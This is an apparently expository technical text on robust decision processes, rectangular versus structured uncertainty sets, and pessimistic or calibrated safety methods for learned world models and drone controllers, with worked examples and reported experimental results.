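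A computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for *v*, calculating the right side for every state, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. The method works because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states, so the computer can solve many small problems instead of one large one.

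The set can come from data. If it contains the real probabilities with 95% confidence, then we can be at least 95% confident that the policy's real value is no lower than the calculated one.

### One unknown, three answers

In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. Only one has a reward of 1 behind it, and the agent doesn't know which. After each visit it returns to the start, so it can collect a reward at most every second step. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the correct door would be worth 4.74.

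| What the adversary may do | The agent's best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide about each door separately | Any | 0 |
| Move the reward before every choice | Choose at random every time | 2.37 |
| Place the reward once | Choose at random once, then use what it found | 4.29 |

In the first row, the set is rectangular by state and action, so the adversary can leave both doors empty even though the designer knows that one of them has a reward. In the second row, the set is s-rectangular, so the adversary has to choose the probabilities for all the actions in a state together, before it sees the agent's action. Choosing a door at random then guarantees some expected reward, but a fixed choice does not. In the third row, the agent learns from its first attempt, so if it finds nothing, it knows to choose the other door from then on.

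Rectangular sets do not account for this kind of learning. Grand-Clément proves that they are exactly right when the probabilities may change at every step and the adversary knows the agent's current state. But they can be far too cautious when the unknown is a fixed fact about the world.

### What a shared parameter is worth

The agent can lose just as much when it has nothing to learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a machine has two positions, left and right, and starts on the left. At every step, its next position is left with probability *p* and right otherwise, regardless of its current position. The agent earns 1 whenever the position stays the same. Suppose we add an option to decline to play at the start and collect 0.3 per step instead, which is worth 3 in total when γ = 0.9.

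The designer knows only that *p* is between 0 and 1 and is the same in both positions. The first step then pays *p* on average, and each later one pays *p*² + (1−*p*)². The total value is

$$p + 9\,\bigl[p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr]$$

where 9 is the discounted weight of all the later steps. The expression is lowest at *p* ≈ 0.47, where it equals 4.99. The agent should play, because even the worst *p* gives it more than 3.

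A rectangular set lets the adversary use *p* = 0 when the machine is on the left and *p* = 1 when it is on the right. The machine then changes position at every step and pays nothing, so a robust agent declines to play. No single *p* could do this, because a low *p* moves the machine out of the left position but keeps it in the right one.

| Possible values of *p* | Guaranteed value, shared *p* | Guaranteed value, rectangular set |
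|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4.99 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.99 | 4.00 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4.99 | 4.50 |

More data narrows the range and shrinks the difference. The rectangular set therefore does the most harm when the designer knows the structure well but has only a rough idea of the parameter values, as with a new robot whose friction nobody has measured.

### Why designers do not simply keep the structure

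With one shared parameter, a computer can try many values of *p*, but this becomes impractical with hundreds of parameters. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that calculating the worst-case value is NP-hard for general sets, even for a fixed policy. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating it is also NP-hard.

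A proof by Grand-Clément shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a map of cities joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts in a home city, makes no decisions and earns 1 for each day spent there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the choices for different cities are linked because the probabilities on the roads into each city must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out of it.

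To keep the reward low, the adversary must keep the traveller away from home. The rule limits the average round trip to as many days as there are cities, so the value can't fall below that of a tour that visits every city once before returning. With ten cities and γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 1.535. Deciding whether the adversary can reach it is equivalent to deciding whether such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Without the coupling rule, the adversary could treat each city separately and the calculation would be easy.

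Grand-Clément shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state after all mixtures of its members are included.

### Compromises and newer results

One compromise is a factor-based, or r-rectangular, set. Each row of the transition table is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. The adversary chooses each factor once, and the same choice applies in every state. The two-position machine has a single factor, the pair (*p*, 1−*p*).

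Sharing factors across states helps less than a designer might expect. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the calculation is fast, but Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case value is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor-based one. The adversary's worst version of a factor is the same wherever it appears, so having to use it everywhere does not weaken the adversary. If the reward also depends on the next state, as it does in the two-position machine, sharing can change the worst-case value a great deal, but the problem is then NP-hard in general, even with one factor. Factors still make it possible to pool data, since observations from many states help to estimate the same few distributions.

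Another compromise, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the adversary make the transitions depart from the nominal model at most *k* times along a trajectory. The Bellman method works again if each state also includes the number of departures so far. With 1,000 original states and *k* = 3, this makes 4,000 such states. But the agent has to know how many departures have occurred, and Grand-Clément questions how it could count them when it sees only the next state.

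Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the combined size of all the errors, so an adversary who changes one state a lot can change the others less. Their set is like a ball, and a rectangular set around it is like a box. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of the cube that encloses it. Most of the cube consists of models in which many transitions are badly wrong at once, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely. The difference in volume exaggerates the effect on a worst-case calculation, though, because a corner of the cube is only 3.2 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

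To find the worst case, Kumar and colleagues write the ball as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the error budget among states and actions. The worst case within each set is easy to find, but there are infinitely many sets. The usual hardness proof relies on sets with many separate constraints, so it does not apply to the ball. Whether a fast exact method exists remains open, and they call the problem "potentially tractable". Their algorithms clearly outperformed brute-force search.

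*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) builds on the two-doors example, assuming that the real probabilities stay fixed and that the goal is the highest average reward over unlimited time. Under these assumptions, any online learning method whose regret grows more slowly than time gives an optimal robust policy, even if the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. The paper also constructs a policy that tests the possible models as it runs and keeps its early losses below a constant bound. Temporary losses of any size don't affect an average over unlimited time, so this goal suits a warehouse robot, where early mistakes are more tolerable, better than a surgical one.

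### How far the likeness to μ goes

A rectangular set resembles the block-diagonal Δ of μ analysis because both treat the unknowns as independent. For the espresso machine, that assumption raised the guaranteed tolerance because it ruled out the leaks between channels that a full matrix allows. But it lowers the guaranteed value for the two-position machine, because it adds models that a single shared *p* would exclude.

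In robust control, the counterpart of a shared *p* is a single unknown number that appears in several places in Δ. Treating each appearance as a separate error lowers the tolerance there too, as it did for the matrix *N* and the distillation column's gains.

The two problems match in three ways. First, both simplifications are safe, because enlarging the set can only lower the worst-case value and allowing more errors can only raise μ. Second, both problems are NP-hard in their general form. Third, both simplifications become exact when the unknowns may vary over time. The rectangular set is exact for probabilities that change at every step, and the bound from a single scaling *D* is exact for errors that change arbitrarily.

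Otherwise, the likeness is only suggestive. μ measures how large the errors can become before a loop goes unstable. A discounted sum of bounded rewards can't grow without limit, so robust decision processes are used to measure how much value is lost for an uncertainty set of a given size. Engineers know from long experience that the upper bound on μ is usually close to the true value. Nothing comparable holds for rectangular sets, which can lose the entire value, as in the two-position machine.

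A designer can at least measure the gap for a particular policy. The rectangular set gives a lower limit on the worst-case value, and any single model from the original set gives an upper limit. If the limits are far apart, representing the shared parameters may be worth the effort.

### Pessimism in learned models

A neural world model has no table of probabilities, and its designers rarely know which of its errors go together. They approximate the adversary instead. MOPO, which Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, describe as an extension of MBPO to learning from recordings alone, does so with a penalty:

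1. Train several networks on the recordings to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Start short imagined rollouts from recorded states.
3. Subtract λ*u*(*s*, *a*) from each predicted reward, where *u* estimates the model's error for that state and action.
4. Train the policy on the reduced rewards.

The original method set *u* to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicted. Many later versions use ensemble disagreement.

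The penalty stands in for a rectangular set. Suppose that *u* really is an upper limit on the share of probability that the model misplaces, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. As in the simulation lemma, the error can then change the expected value of the next state by at most *uh*, where *h* is the effective horizon:

$$\min_{P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\,v(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} \hat P_{s,a}(s')\,v(s') - u(s,a)\,h$$

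Here *P̂* is the learned model. A penalty of γ*hu* is therefore at least as cautious as the full worst case. With γ = 0.99 and *u* = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99, which cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. In practice, designers choose λ by trial and error, and nobody has shown that *u* bounds the real error, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the policy may still work well.

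MOReL, another method for learning from recordings, replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off:

1. Train several networks on the recordings.
2. Mark a state and action as unfamiliar if any two of the predictions differ by more than a threshold.
3. Change the model so that every unfamiliar transition leads to an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives a large penalty.
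4. Find the best policy in the changed model.

The uncertainty set corresponding to MOReL contains a single model for familiar transitions and every possible outcome for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a plan has a predicted return of 100 but includes one doubtful transition near its start. A MOPO penalty of 5 would reduce the return to about 95. MOReL would reject the plan if the learned models' disagreement about that transition were just above the threshold, and accept it at full value if the disagreement were just below.

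Both methods evaluate each state and action separately, so they have the same weakness as rectangular sets. A robot on an unfamiliar floor is penalized at every step, even though a few steps might show how slippery the floor is. Both methods also depend on an error estimate that is relevant to the task, and in Wang's navigation experiment the robot with a disagreement penalty collided more often. Explicit pessimism is not always necessary either, since NEUBAY did about as well as the leading cautious methods without it.

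### An adversary that picks the model

Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, puts the adversary into the training itself. The method trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, and two policies that play against each other. One chooses the agent's actions. The other looks at the state and the action, and picks which network in the ensemble will carry out the transition. Training repeats three steps:

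1. Collect new experience with the agent's policy.
2. Fit the networks to all the experience so far.
3. Improve the agent's policy to raise the reward, and the adversary's to lower it.

This set is also rectangular by state and action. Foffano's experiments use three networks, so the adversary can assign networks to ten different transitions in 59,049 ways, but in only three if it has to keep the same network throughout. Most of the 59,049 combinations match none of the three trained models. To make the adversary explore more of its options, Foffano also tried having it pick a network at random with probability ε. At ε = 1 the method becomes ordinary training with an ensemble.

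On three small standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, Foffano found that training against the adversary gave better results than trusting the learned model. These tasks are far simpler than the ones current world models are used for. The adversary can choose only among errors that the ensemble contains, so if all three networks wrongly predict that a wet floor is safe, the adversary has no bad outcome to pick.

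### Randomising the parameters

Domain randomisation keeps the structure that these methods lose. At the start of each episode, the computer draws one value for each uncertain simulator parameter and keeps it until the episode ends. A low friction coefficient therefore applies in every state the robot visits during that episode, just as *p* applies in both positions of the machine.

If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, playing the machine is worth 6.5 on average, compared with 4.99 in the worst case. This kind of training maximises the average, so it favours playing even more strongly, but it gives no guarantee for an unfavourable *p*. Foffano describes an intermediate method that trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns. Playing the machine is worth an average of 5.00 over the worst tenth of the possible values of *p*, which is almost the same as the worst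 case.

Because the parameters stay fixed during an episode, a policy with memory can also learn them during the episode, like the agent that remembers which door had the reward. A policy that reacts only to the current state has to use one compromise for all parameter values. In either case, the designer must know which parameters to vary.

### A learned simulator on real robots

Li and colleagues trained policies in a learned model and ran them on real machines, using neither an adversary nor an uncertainty penalty in their training algorithm. Their network takes the last 32 observations and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds of movement, and predicts the next observation. They trained it to predict eight steps ahead from its own output, so that it would learn to work with inputs that contain its own errors. A version trained on simulated walking closely predicted recordings from a real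 ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, well beyond eight steps.

Li and colleagues trained their policies on imagined rollouts of more than a hundred steps. They acknowledge that a policy can exploit the model's errors and that long rollouts make this worse. Still, the policies ran on an ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, and they report "minimal performance loss". The result shows that a learned model can be accurate enough to train a walking robot, but it leaves open how the robots would cope with conditions missing from the model's training data, which is where a pessimistic method is supposed to help.

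## Can the errors of a high-dimensional learned model be bounded usefully?

MOPO and MOReL only approximate a worst case. To define an explicit worst case for a world model, a designer has to specify which states could have followed besides the predicted one. The simplest choice is a ball containing every latent state within a fixed distance of the prediction. Like a bound on the size of Δ alone, the ball ignores any structure in the error. Latent coordinates also have no physical units, so an engineer cannot tell by inspection whether the radius is reasonable.

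### What latent distance measures

A world model can give a safe situation and an unsafe one almost identical latent states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) showed this with a simulated marble in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The world model receives camera images and the marble's position and speed. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it, so the median distance between the two latent states of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between scenes from different pairs.

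A larger uncertainty set does not repair this. Until the marble hits the block, the predicted and observed latent states can agree almost perfectly.

Mootz and colleagues then trained safety filters, which check each proposed action and brake if it looks dangerous. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous pushes and ran the same planner with every filter.

| Latent space the filter reads | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
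|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| World model | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels alone | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The separate encoder kept information about the block, so its filter could distinguish most of the paired scenes and needed to brake less. These results come from one maze and one world model.

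Latent distance can also mislead a planner that uses it to measure progress. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) report in *Pixels to Proofs* that their planner pushed a T-shaped block into place in only 52% of attempts. They blame the planner's reliance on straight-line distance to the goal's latent state.

### What a thousand dimensions do to a ball

Suppose the states a robot can reach form a three-dimensional sheet in a 1,000-dimensional latent space. The sheet is nearly flat close to the predicted state. A random step of length 1 has, on average, 3/1,000 of its squared length along the sheet, so it moves about 0.05 along the sheet and 0.998 away from it. Almost every point in the ball around the predicted state is therefore a state the robot cannot reach.

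A worst-case search makes this problem worse because it looks for the point with the worst predicted outcome. Where the networks that predict outcomes have had no training data, their output is arbitrary, and some of it will predict disaster. The search finds those predictions, and the planner rejects a safe action because of them.

Measuring a learned model's error everywhere is impractical when its state has many dimensions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a simulated car whose true state is three numbers, two for position and one for heading. Dividing each into 50 intervals gives 125,000 cells. The 4,000 training runs of 100 steps give 400,000 observations, or about three per cell. But the random part of the car's latent state has 32 numbers. Dividing each of those into 50 intervals would give about 2 × 10⁵⁴ cells, and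 even two intervals each would give 4.3 billion.

Smoothness reduces the amount of data needed because a designer can interpolate between measurements. Suppose each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the designer wants to know the error everywhere to within 0.01. Ignoring constants and noise, the designer needs measurements about 0.01 apart if the error changes no faster than the coordinates. If the error's slope also changes gradually, interpolation is accurate to about the square of the spacing, so measurements can be 0.1 apart.

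| Dimensions | Measurements, error changes gradually | Measurements, slope also changes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| 32 | 10⁶⁴ | 10³² |

Smoothness halves the exponent, but that is not nearly enough in 32 dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension helps far more. If the latent states that occur lie close to a three-dimensional manifold, the first row applies however many coordinates the latent space has. The bound then holds only near the manifold, so a worst-case search must also stay near it.

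### LUCID

Seo and Bajcsy propose a set called LUCID, meant to restrict the search to possible states. Their main example is a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The camera images don't show how oily the spatula is, so the same movement sometimes serves the egg and sometimes flips it. A world model trained on such recordings learns to predict a range of outcomes. LUCID uses this range as a proxy for the hidden disturbance and allows alternative predictions that meet two conditions.

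One condition limits its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's prediction. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If both are bell curves with the same standard deviations σ*ᵢ*, and the alternative shifts the means by Δμ*ᵢ*, the divergence is

$$\frac12 \sum_i \left(\frac{\Delta\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Shifting a coordinate by 0.3 adds 0.045 to the divergence if the model's standard deviation there is 1, but 4.5 if it is 0.1. The set is therefore wide in directions where the standard deviation is large and narrow where it is small. Dreamer's training reduces the same divergence, measured between the predicted state and the state the encoder infers from the next observation.

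The other condition is an out-of-distribution test. A separate network scores how unusual a latent state is compared with the training data, and the alternative prediction must put no more than a small share of its probability on states that score above a threshold.

Conformal prediction sets both limits from recordings held back from training. For the car, the procedure for the KL limit is as follows:

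1. Run the model along each of 1,000 held-back trajectories.
2. Record the largest divergence between prediction and observation on each trajectory.
3. Sort the 1,000 values and take the 991st as the limit.

If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the 1,000 old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,001 trajectories are equally likely, its largest divergence stays within the limit with a probability of at least 99%. Because the procedure uses the largest divergence on each trajectory, the guarantee covers all steps of the new trajectory at once. The same procedure sets the out-of-distribution threshold.

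Searching all the allowed predictions would be too slow, so Seo and Bajcsy train an adversary, a network that shifts the mean and spread of each prediction. A critic learns the lowest safety margin the robot can expect from each state, a safety policy learns to raise that margin, and the adversary learns to lower it. All three learn from imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. When the robot runs, a filter lets the task policy act as long as the critic's value for its action is positive, and otherwise switches to the safety policy.

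The set is rectangular, so the adversary can make the spatula slippery at one step and sticky at the next, although a real spatula's surface changes little while the robot serves one egg.

### Taking the set apart

The simulated car drives at 1 metre per second and must avoid a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. In one version, a hidden disturbance may reverse the steering at any step. In the other, it pushes the car sideways or lengthways at up to 0.3 metres per second. Seo and Bajcsy know the car's equations, so they could calculate the exact set of states from which a worst-case disturbance can force a crash. They then changed one part of LUCID at a time. A false alarm is a safe state that the filter classifies as unsafe, and a miss is an unsafe state that it classifies as safe.

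| Uncertainty set | False alarms, reversed steering | Misses, reversed steering | False alarms, pushes | Misses, pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LUCID set | 4% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| No out-of-distribution test | 38% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| KL limit halved | 1% | 14% | 0% | 27% |
| KL limit doubled | 13% | 2% | 73% | 1% |
| Euclidean ball instead of KL | 79% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| None, average prediction only | 1% | 13% | 0% | 34% |

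The version with a Euclidean ball kept the out-of-distribution test and set the ball's radius by the same conformal method, but the ball was far too cautious for one disturbance and too optimistic for the other. A stated coverage rate is therefore not enough to make a set useful, because the set's shape also matters.

The results for the doubled limit give reason for caution about the out-of-distribution test, because false alarms under the pushes rose to 73% even with the test switched on. The filter worked well only within a fairly narrow range of sizes. Conformal prediction finds a size for a given coverage rate, but the designer chooses the rate, and no theorem shows that 99% gives the best balance between false alarms and misses.

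A search will exploit meaningless regions of the model whether it looks for the worst outcome or the best. Seo and Bajcsy also reversed the adversary's goal, so that it looked for the best outcome. Without the out-of-distribution test, it found imaginary escapes from 32% of the states in which a crash was unavoidable even without any disturbance, compared with 6% with the full set.

A simpler method, which draws ten samples from the model's prediction and uses the worst, was about as accurate as LUCID under reversed steering. Reversed steering has only two possible outcomes at each step, so ten samples are usually enough. Under the pushes, which can take any value in a range, the simpler method gave 16% false alarms.

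### Blocks and eggs

In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness vary between runs, and the robot cannot observe them. The "looser set" in the table is LUCID without the out-of-distribution test. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

| Filter | Dreamer policy, success | Dreamer policy, failure | Imitation policy, success | Imitation policy, failure |
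|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Looser set | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| Full LUCID set | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

With the looser set, the adversary produced predictions of blocks falling in ways that no real block could, and the filter always stopped the robot from finishing. The imitation policy had its lowest failure rate with this filter, so a designer who counted only failures would have chosen it.

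The benefit also depends on whether the task policy can continue after the filter intervenes. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 physics settings. With LUCID, 77 of them avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 10 without a filter. But most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs, because a fixed recording cannot adapt to an interruption, and the overall success rate rose only from 33% to 34%.

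On the real robot, the researchers covered the spatula with different kinds of tape to change its friction. They report that LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a further test, a vision-language-action model proposed eight sequences of movements at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the best imagined outcome. Choosing by LUCID's imagined worst cases raised success from 35% to 70%, while choosing by imagined average outcomes did not help. Each method had 20 runs, so the increase was from 7 successes to 14, a difference that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time.

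### What the calibration guarantees

Seo and Bajcsy prove that the calculated safety value never exceeds the real one if the real latent dynamics belong to the set and training finds the true worst case. The proof also assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict the future. The encoder that dropped the block would violate this assumption.

Conformal prediction is supposed to establish that the dynamics belong to the set, but its guarantee holds only on average over all runs. In the marble maze, the filter that used the world model's latent space accepted about 2% of all dangerous pushes, as intended, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. It still met the overall target because most dangerous pushes sent the marble into a wall.

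The number of held-back runs also limits the guarantee. Seo and Bajcsy used 50 for the egg, which can support a coverage rate of at most 50/51, or 98%. The real rate also depends on which 50 runs they recorded. A formula in their appendix, which assumes independent runs, gives a 5% chance that the real rate is below 94%. For the car, with 1,000 runs and a target of 99%, it gives a 5% chance that the real rate is below 98.4%.

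Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the robot tilts the spatula too far in 1% of the recorded runs, and the model is badly wrong only in those runs. An error limit with 99% coverage can fail on all of them. If a new planner tilts the spatula that far in half of its runs, coverage falls to 50%, even though the calibration was correct for the old behaviour. Model exploitation can lead a planner to choose exactly these movements. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random pushes and left a bound for the planner's own choices to future work.

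The guarantee for the out-of-distribution threshold ensures only that the test accepts most ordinary states. A test that accepted every state would also satisfy it, so the guarantee does not ensure that the test rejects impossible states.

Training weakens the guarantee further. The two conditions enter the adversary's objective as penalties, so the adversary can break them if doing so lowers the safety value by more than the penalty. It may also fail to find the worst case inside the set, which would make the filter overestimate safety. In the car model, it changes only the 32 random numbers of the latent state and leaves the other 512 as predicted. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to converge to the solution of the game.

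Nath and colleagues calculate the worst case with robust model predictive control instead of training an adversary to find it. Their error set is an ellipsoid, much like the KL set with fixed spreads. A network learns the ellipsoid's shape for each state and action, and conformal prediction sets its size. The planner then computes a tube around the planned path that should contain the real path, and keeps the whole tube within the safety limits and a region of typical latent states.

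In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. The full method kept the gripper within the limit in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for a version that stayed in the typical region but did not allow for model error. When two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, the figures were 100% and 69%. On a simpler arm, both versions were always safe.

Their theorem states that the real path stays in the tube with a chosen probability, and it divides the permitted risk among the steps. A 5% risk over 40 steps, for example, leaves 0.125% for each step and requires at least 799 held-back transitions. The theorem also assumes that errors made while the controller runs are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues tried to make this plausible by calibrating on runs with varied starts and goals, but that does not prove the errors are exchangeable.

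### Updating the bound while the robot runs

A robot can also adjust its error bound using what it observes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Their uncertainty set is a ball around the next prediction, and its radius is a percentile of the errors so far. The percentile starts at the 80th, rises by four points whenever an error exceeds the radius, and falls by one point otherwise, so in the long run about 20% of errors exceed the radius.

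For any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, the share that exceeds the radius after *T* steps differs from 20% by at most 17/*T*. The robot takes 15 steps a second, so after ten seconds at most about 31% of the errors have exceeded the radius. The bound does not limit when these errors occur, so they could all fall in the moments before an accident.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a large ball contains latent states with no physical meaning. They choose the cap by conformal prediction on whole trajectories, which reintroduces the assumption of exchangeability. With the settings for their real robot, the combined theorem guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the fraction of errors exceeding the radius is at most 0.45 + 17/*T*. They point out that the filter's recovery movements can break the exchangeability assumption if the calibration runs contain no such movements.

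The method works better in Cao and Bansal's experiments than such a weak guarantee would suggest. In one simulation, a car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside, because they all made the same mistake. But the observed error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time. In a test on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, they fed the world model delayed images, and their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. However, the method can react only after it observes an error, so it can't prevent an accident that happens at the first large error.

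### Predicting hallucinations

Researchers use "hallucination", a term borrowed from language models, for predictions that look convincing but could not happen. *MEND* (2026) distinguishes states that no action could produce, such as one where a wall has dissolved, from states that only a different action could produce. LUCID's out-of-distribution test can catch a dissolved wall if it looks unlike the training data. A wrong response to an action may look ordinary, so only the KL limit restricts it. That limit is centred on the model's own prediction, so it does not help if that prediction is the hallucination.

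In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks. They found hallucinations at every stage. The encoder and decoder sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. The dynamics model sometimes ignored the action. In long rollouts of Pong, the ball could jump back into play after a point.

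They tested three warning signals that need no extra training:

- Decode the predicted latent state into a picture, encode the picture again, and measure how far the latent state has moved.
- Measure how much the prediction still changes in the last stages of its calculation.
- Repeat the prediction with different random numbers and measure the spread.

All three signals had a correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in magnitude, after adjustment for the amount of motion in each scene. Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals identify two kinds of failure, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for rollouts that went badly wrong. The amount of motion alone scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the new signals added almost nothing for bad rollouts.

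Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from missing data, and they used the first signal to decide what to collect. For each of ten new tasks, they collected 50 trajectories by seeking out situations where the model seemed likely to hallucinate. With this data, the average score when planning with the model rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The same amount of data from experts or from people playing freely raised it to 0.36, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.23. These averages are based on three episodes per task.

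The improvement from 50 trajectories suggests that each task occupies only a small part of the model's latent space, as the low-dimensional sheet would. If the model had needed data from every cell of that space, so few trajectories would have made no difference. However, the improvement is in average performance, and a correlation of 0.80 can guide data collection but does not bound the error of any single prediction. Hansen and Wang have not yet tested their signals on real robots or on models with billions of parameters.

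## What can be guaranteed when part of the dynamics is known?

A latent world model learns all of its dynamics from data, including relations that engineers already know. For example, a drone's position changes at the rate of its velocity, and its velocity changes in proportion to the total force on it. The force of disturbed air is the part that is hard to write down. A designer can keep the known equations and train a network only on the remainder, called the residual.

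Knowing part of the dynamics restores some of the structure that a purely learned model lacks. In the drone model, the network outputs a force in newtons, which enters only the equation for acceleration. However wrong that force is, it cannot make the modelled drone jump to another place or change the drone's mass. In robust control terms, the error occupies one known block of the uncertainty Δ.

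### A drone that would not land

When a drone comes close to the ground, the air pushed down by its rotors increases their lift. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, found that an ordinary controller left their 1.47-kilogram drone about 13 centimetres too high because of this ground effect. They wrote the drone's motion as

$$m\dot v = mg + f_u + f_a$$

where *m* is the mass, *v* the velocity, *g* gravity, *fᵤ* the rotor force calculated from the motor speeds, and *fₐ* everything the model leaves out. A pilot flew the drone by hand for 350 seconds. At each moment, the researchers obtained *fₐ* by subtracting the known terms from the measured acceleration. They then trained a network with four hidden layers to predict *fₐ* from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands.

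The controller calculates the rotor force it would need in still air and subtracts the predicted *fₐ*. But the prediction depends on the motor commands, which the controller has not yet calculated. Shi and colleagues therefore feed the previous command into the network and use the result to calculate the next one. This creates a feedback loop inside the controller, and the loop could diverge if the network responds too strongly to commands.

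To prevent this, they cap the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then sets negative values to zero. Setting negative values to zero never increases the difference between two inputs, so the product of the matrices' gains is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. If five matrices each have a gain of 2, the limit is 32. Spectral normalisation rescales every matrix during training to keep the product at a chosen value. The inner loop converges if the cap times the gain from force to motor command is below 1, as in the small gain theorem.

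### What the stability proof assumes

The proof combines the velocity error and the position error into one quantity, the velocity error plus Λ times the position error. If the network is never wrong by more than ε, the position error eventually shrinks to at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Lambda\,(K - L\rho)}$$

Here *K* is the feedback gain, *L* is the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how much the command changes between steps, relative to the tracking error. With invented values of ε = 0.3 newtons, *K* = 4, *L*ρ = 1 and Λ = 2, the drone ends up within 5 centimetres of its target.

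The assumption about ρ is too strict as written because it requires the command to stay constant whenever the tracking error is zero, which is impossible if the target's acceleration keeps changing. Allowing an extra change of *c* per step fixes the argument and replaces ε with ε + *Lc*.

A more serious problem is that Shi and colleagues assume the bound ε on the network's prediction error. They support it by observing that networks usually predict well on data similar to their training data. Limiting how fast the network's output can change is not enough to establish ε either. Suppose the prediction is off by 0.1 newtons at a recorded height, and neither the prediction nor the true force changes by more than 2 newtons per metre. Five centimetres away, the error is at most 0.1 + (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.3 newtons. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on the network, but the limit on the true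 force has to come from physics or measurement.

In the experiments, the learned force removed the 13-centimetre landing error. A second network, trained on flights near a table, cut the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres on an elliptical path that passed close over the table and off its edge. A network trained without spectral normalisation sometimes gave unexpected outputs that led to a crash.

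### The same idea on a slope

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, repeated the landing test on another drone and then changed the surroundings. They compared the learned force model with an extended state observer, which treats the unknown force as an additional variable and estimates it from the difference between expected and measured motion. In their own controller, the network predicts the force and the observer estimates the part that the prediction misses.

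The table gives height errors in centimetres for networks trained on landings on flat ground. The first two columns show the errors after the drone has settled, and the last shows the root-mean-square error in flight.

| Controller | Flat ground | Beside a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic feedback | 10.95 | Not reported | 4.08 |
| With network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
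| With observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| With both | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

In fast flight, the network alone performed worse than no network, and the combined controller only matched basic feedback. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of fast flight reduced the combined controller's error to 0.89 centimetres.

The stability proof assumes limits on the network's Lipschitz constant, on how fast the command changes, and on how fast the real disturbance changes. It does not assume that the network is accurate. The tracking error stays bounded even if the prediction is poor, although the bound may be too large to be useful.

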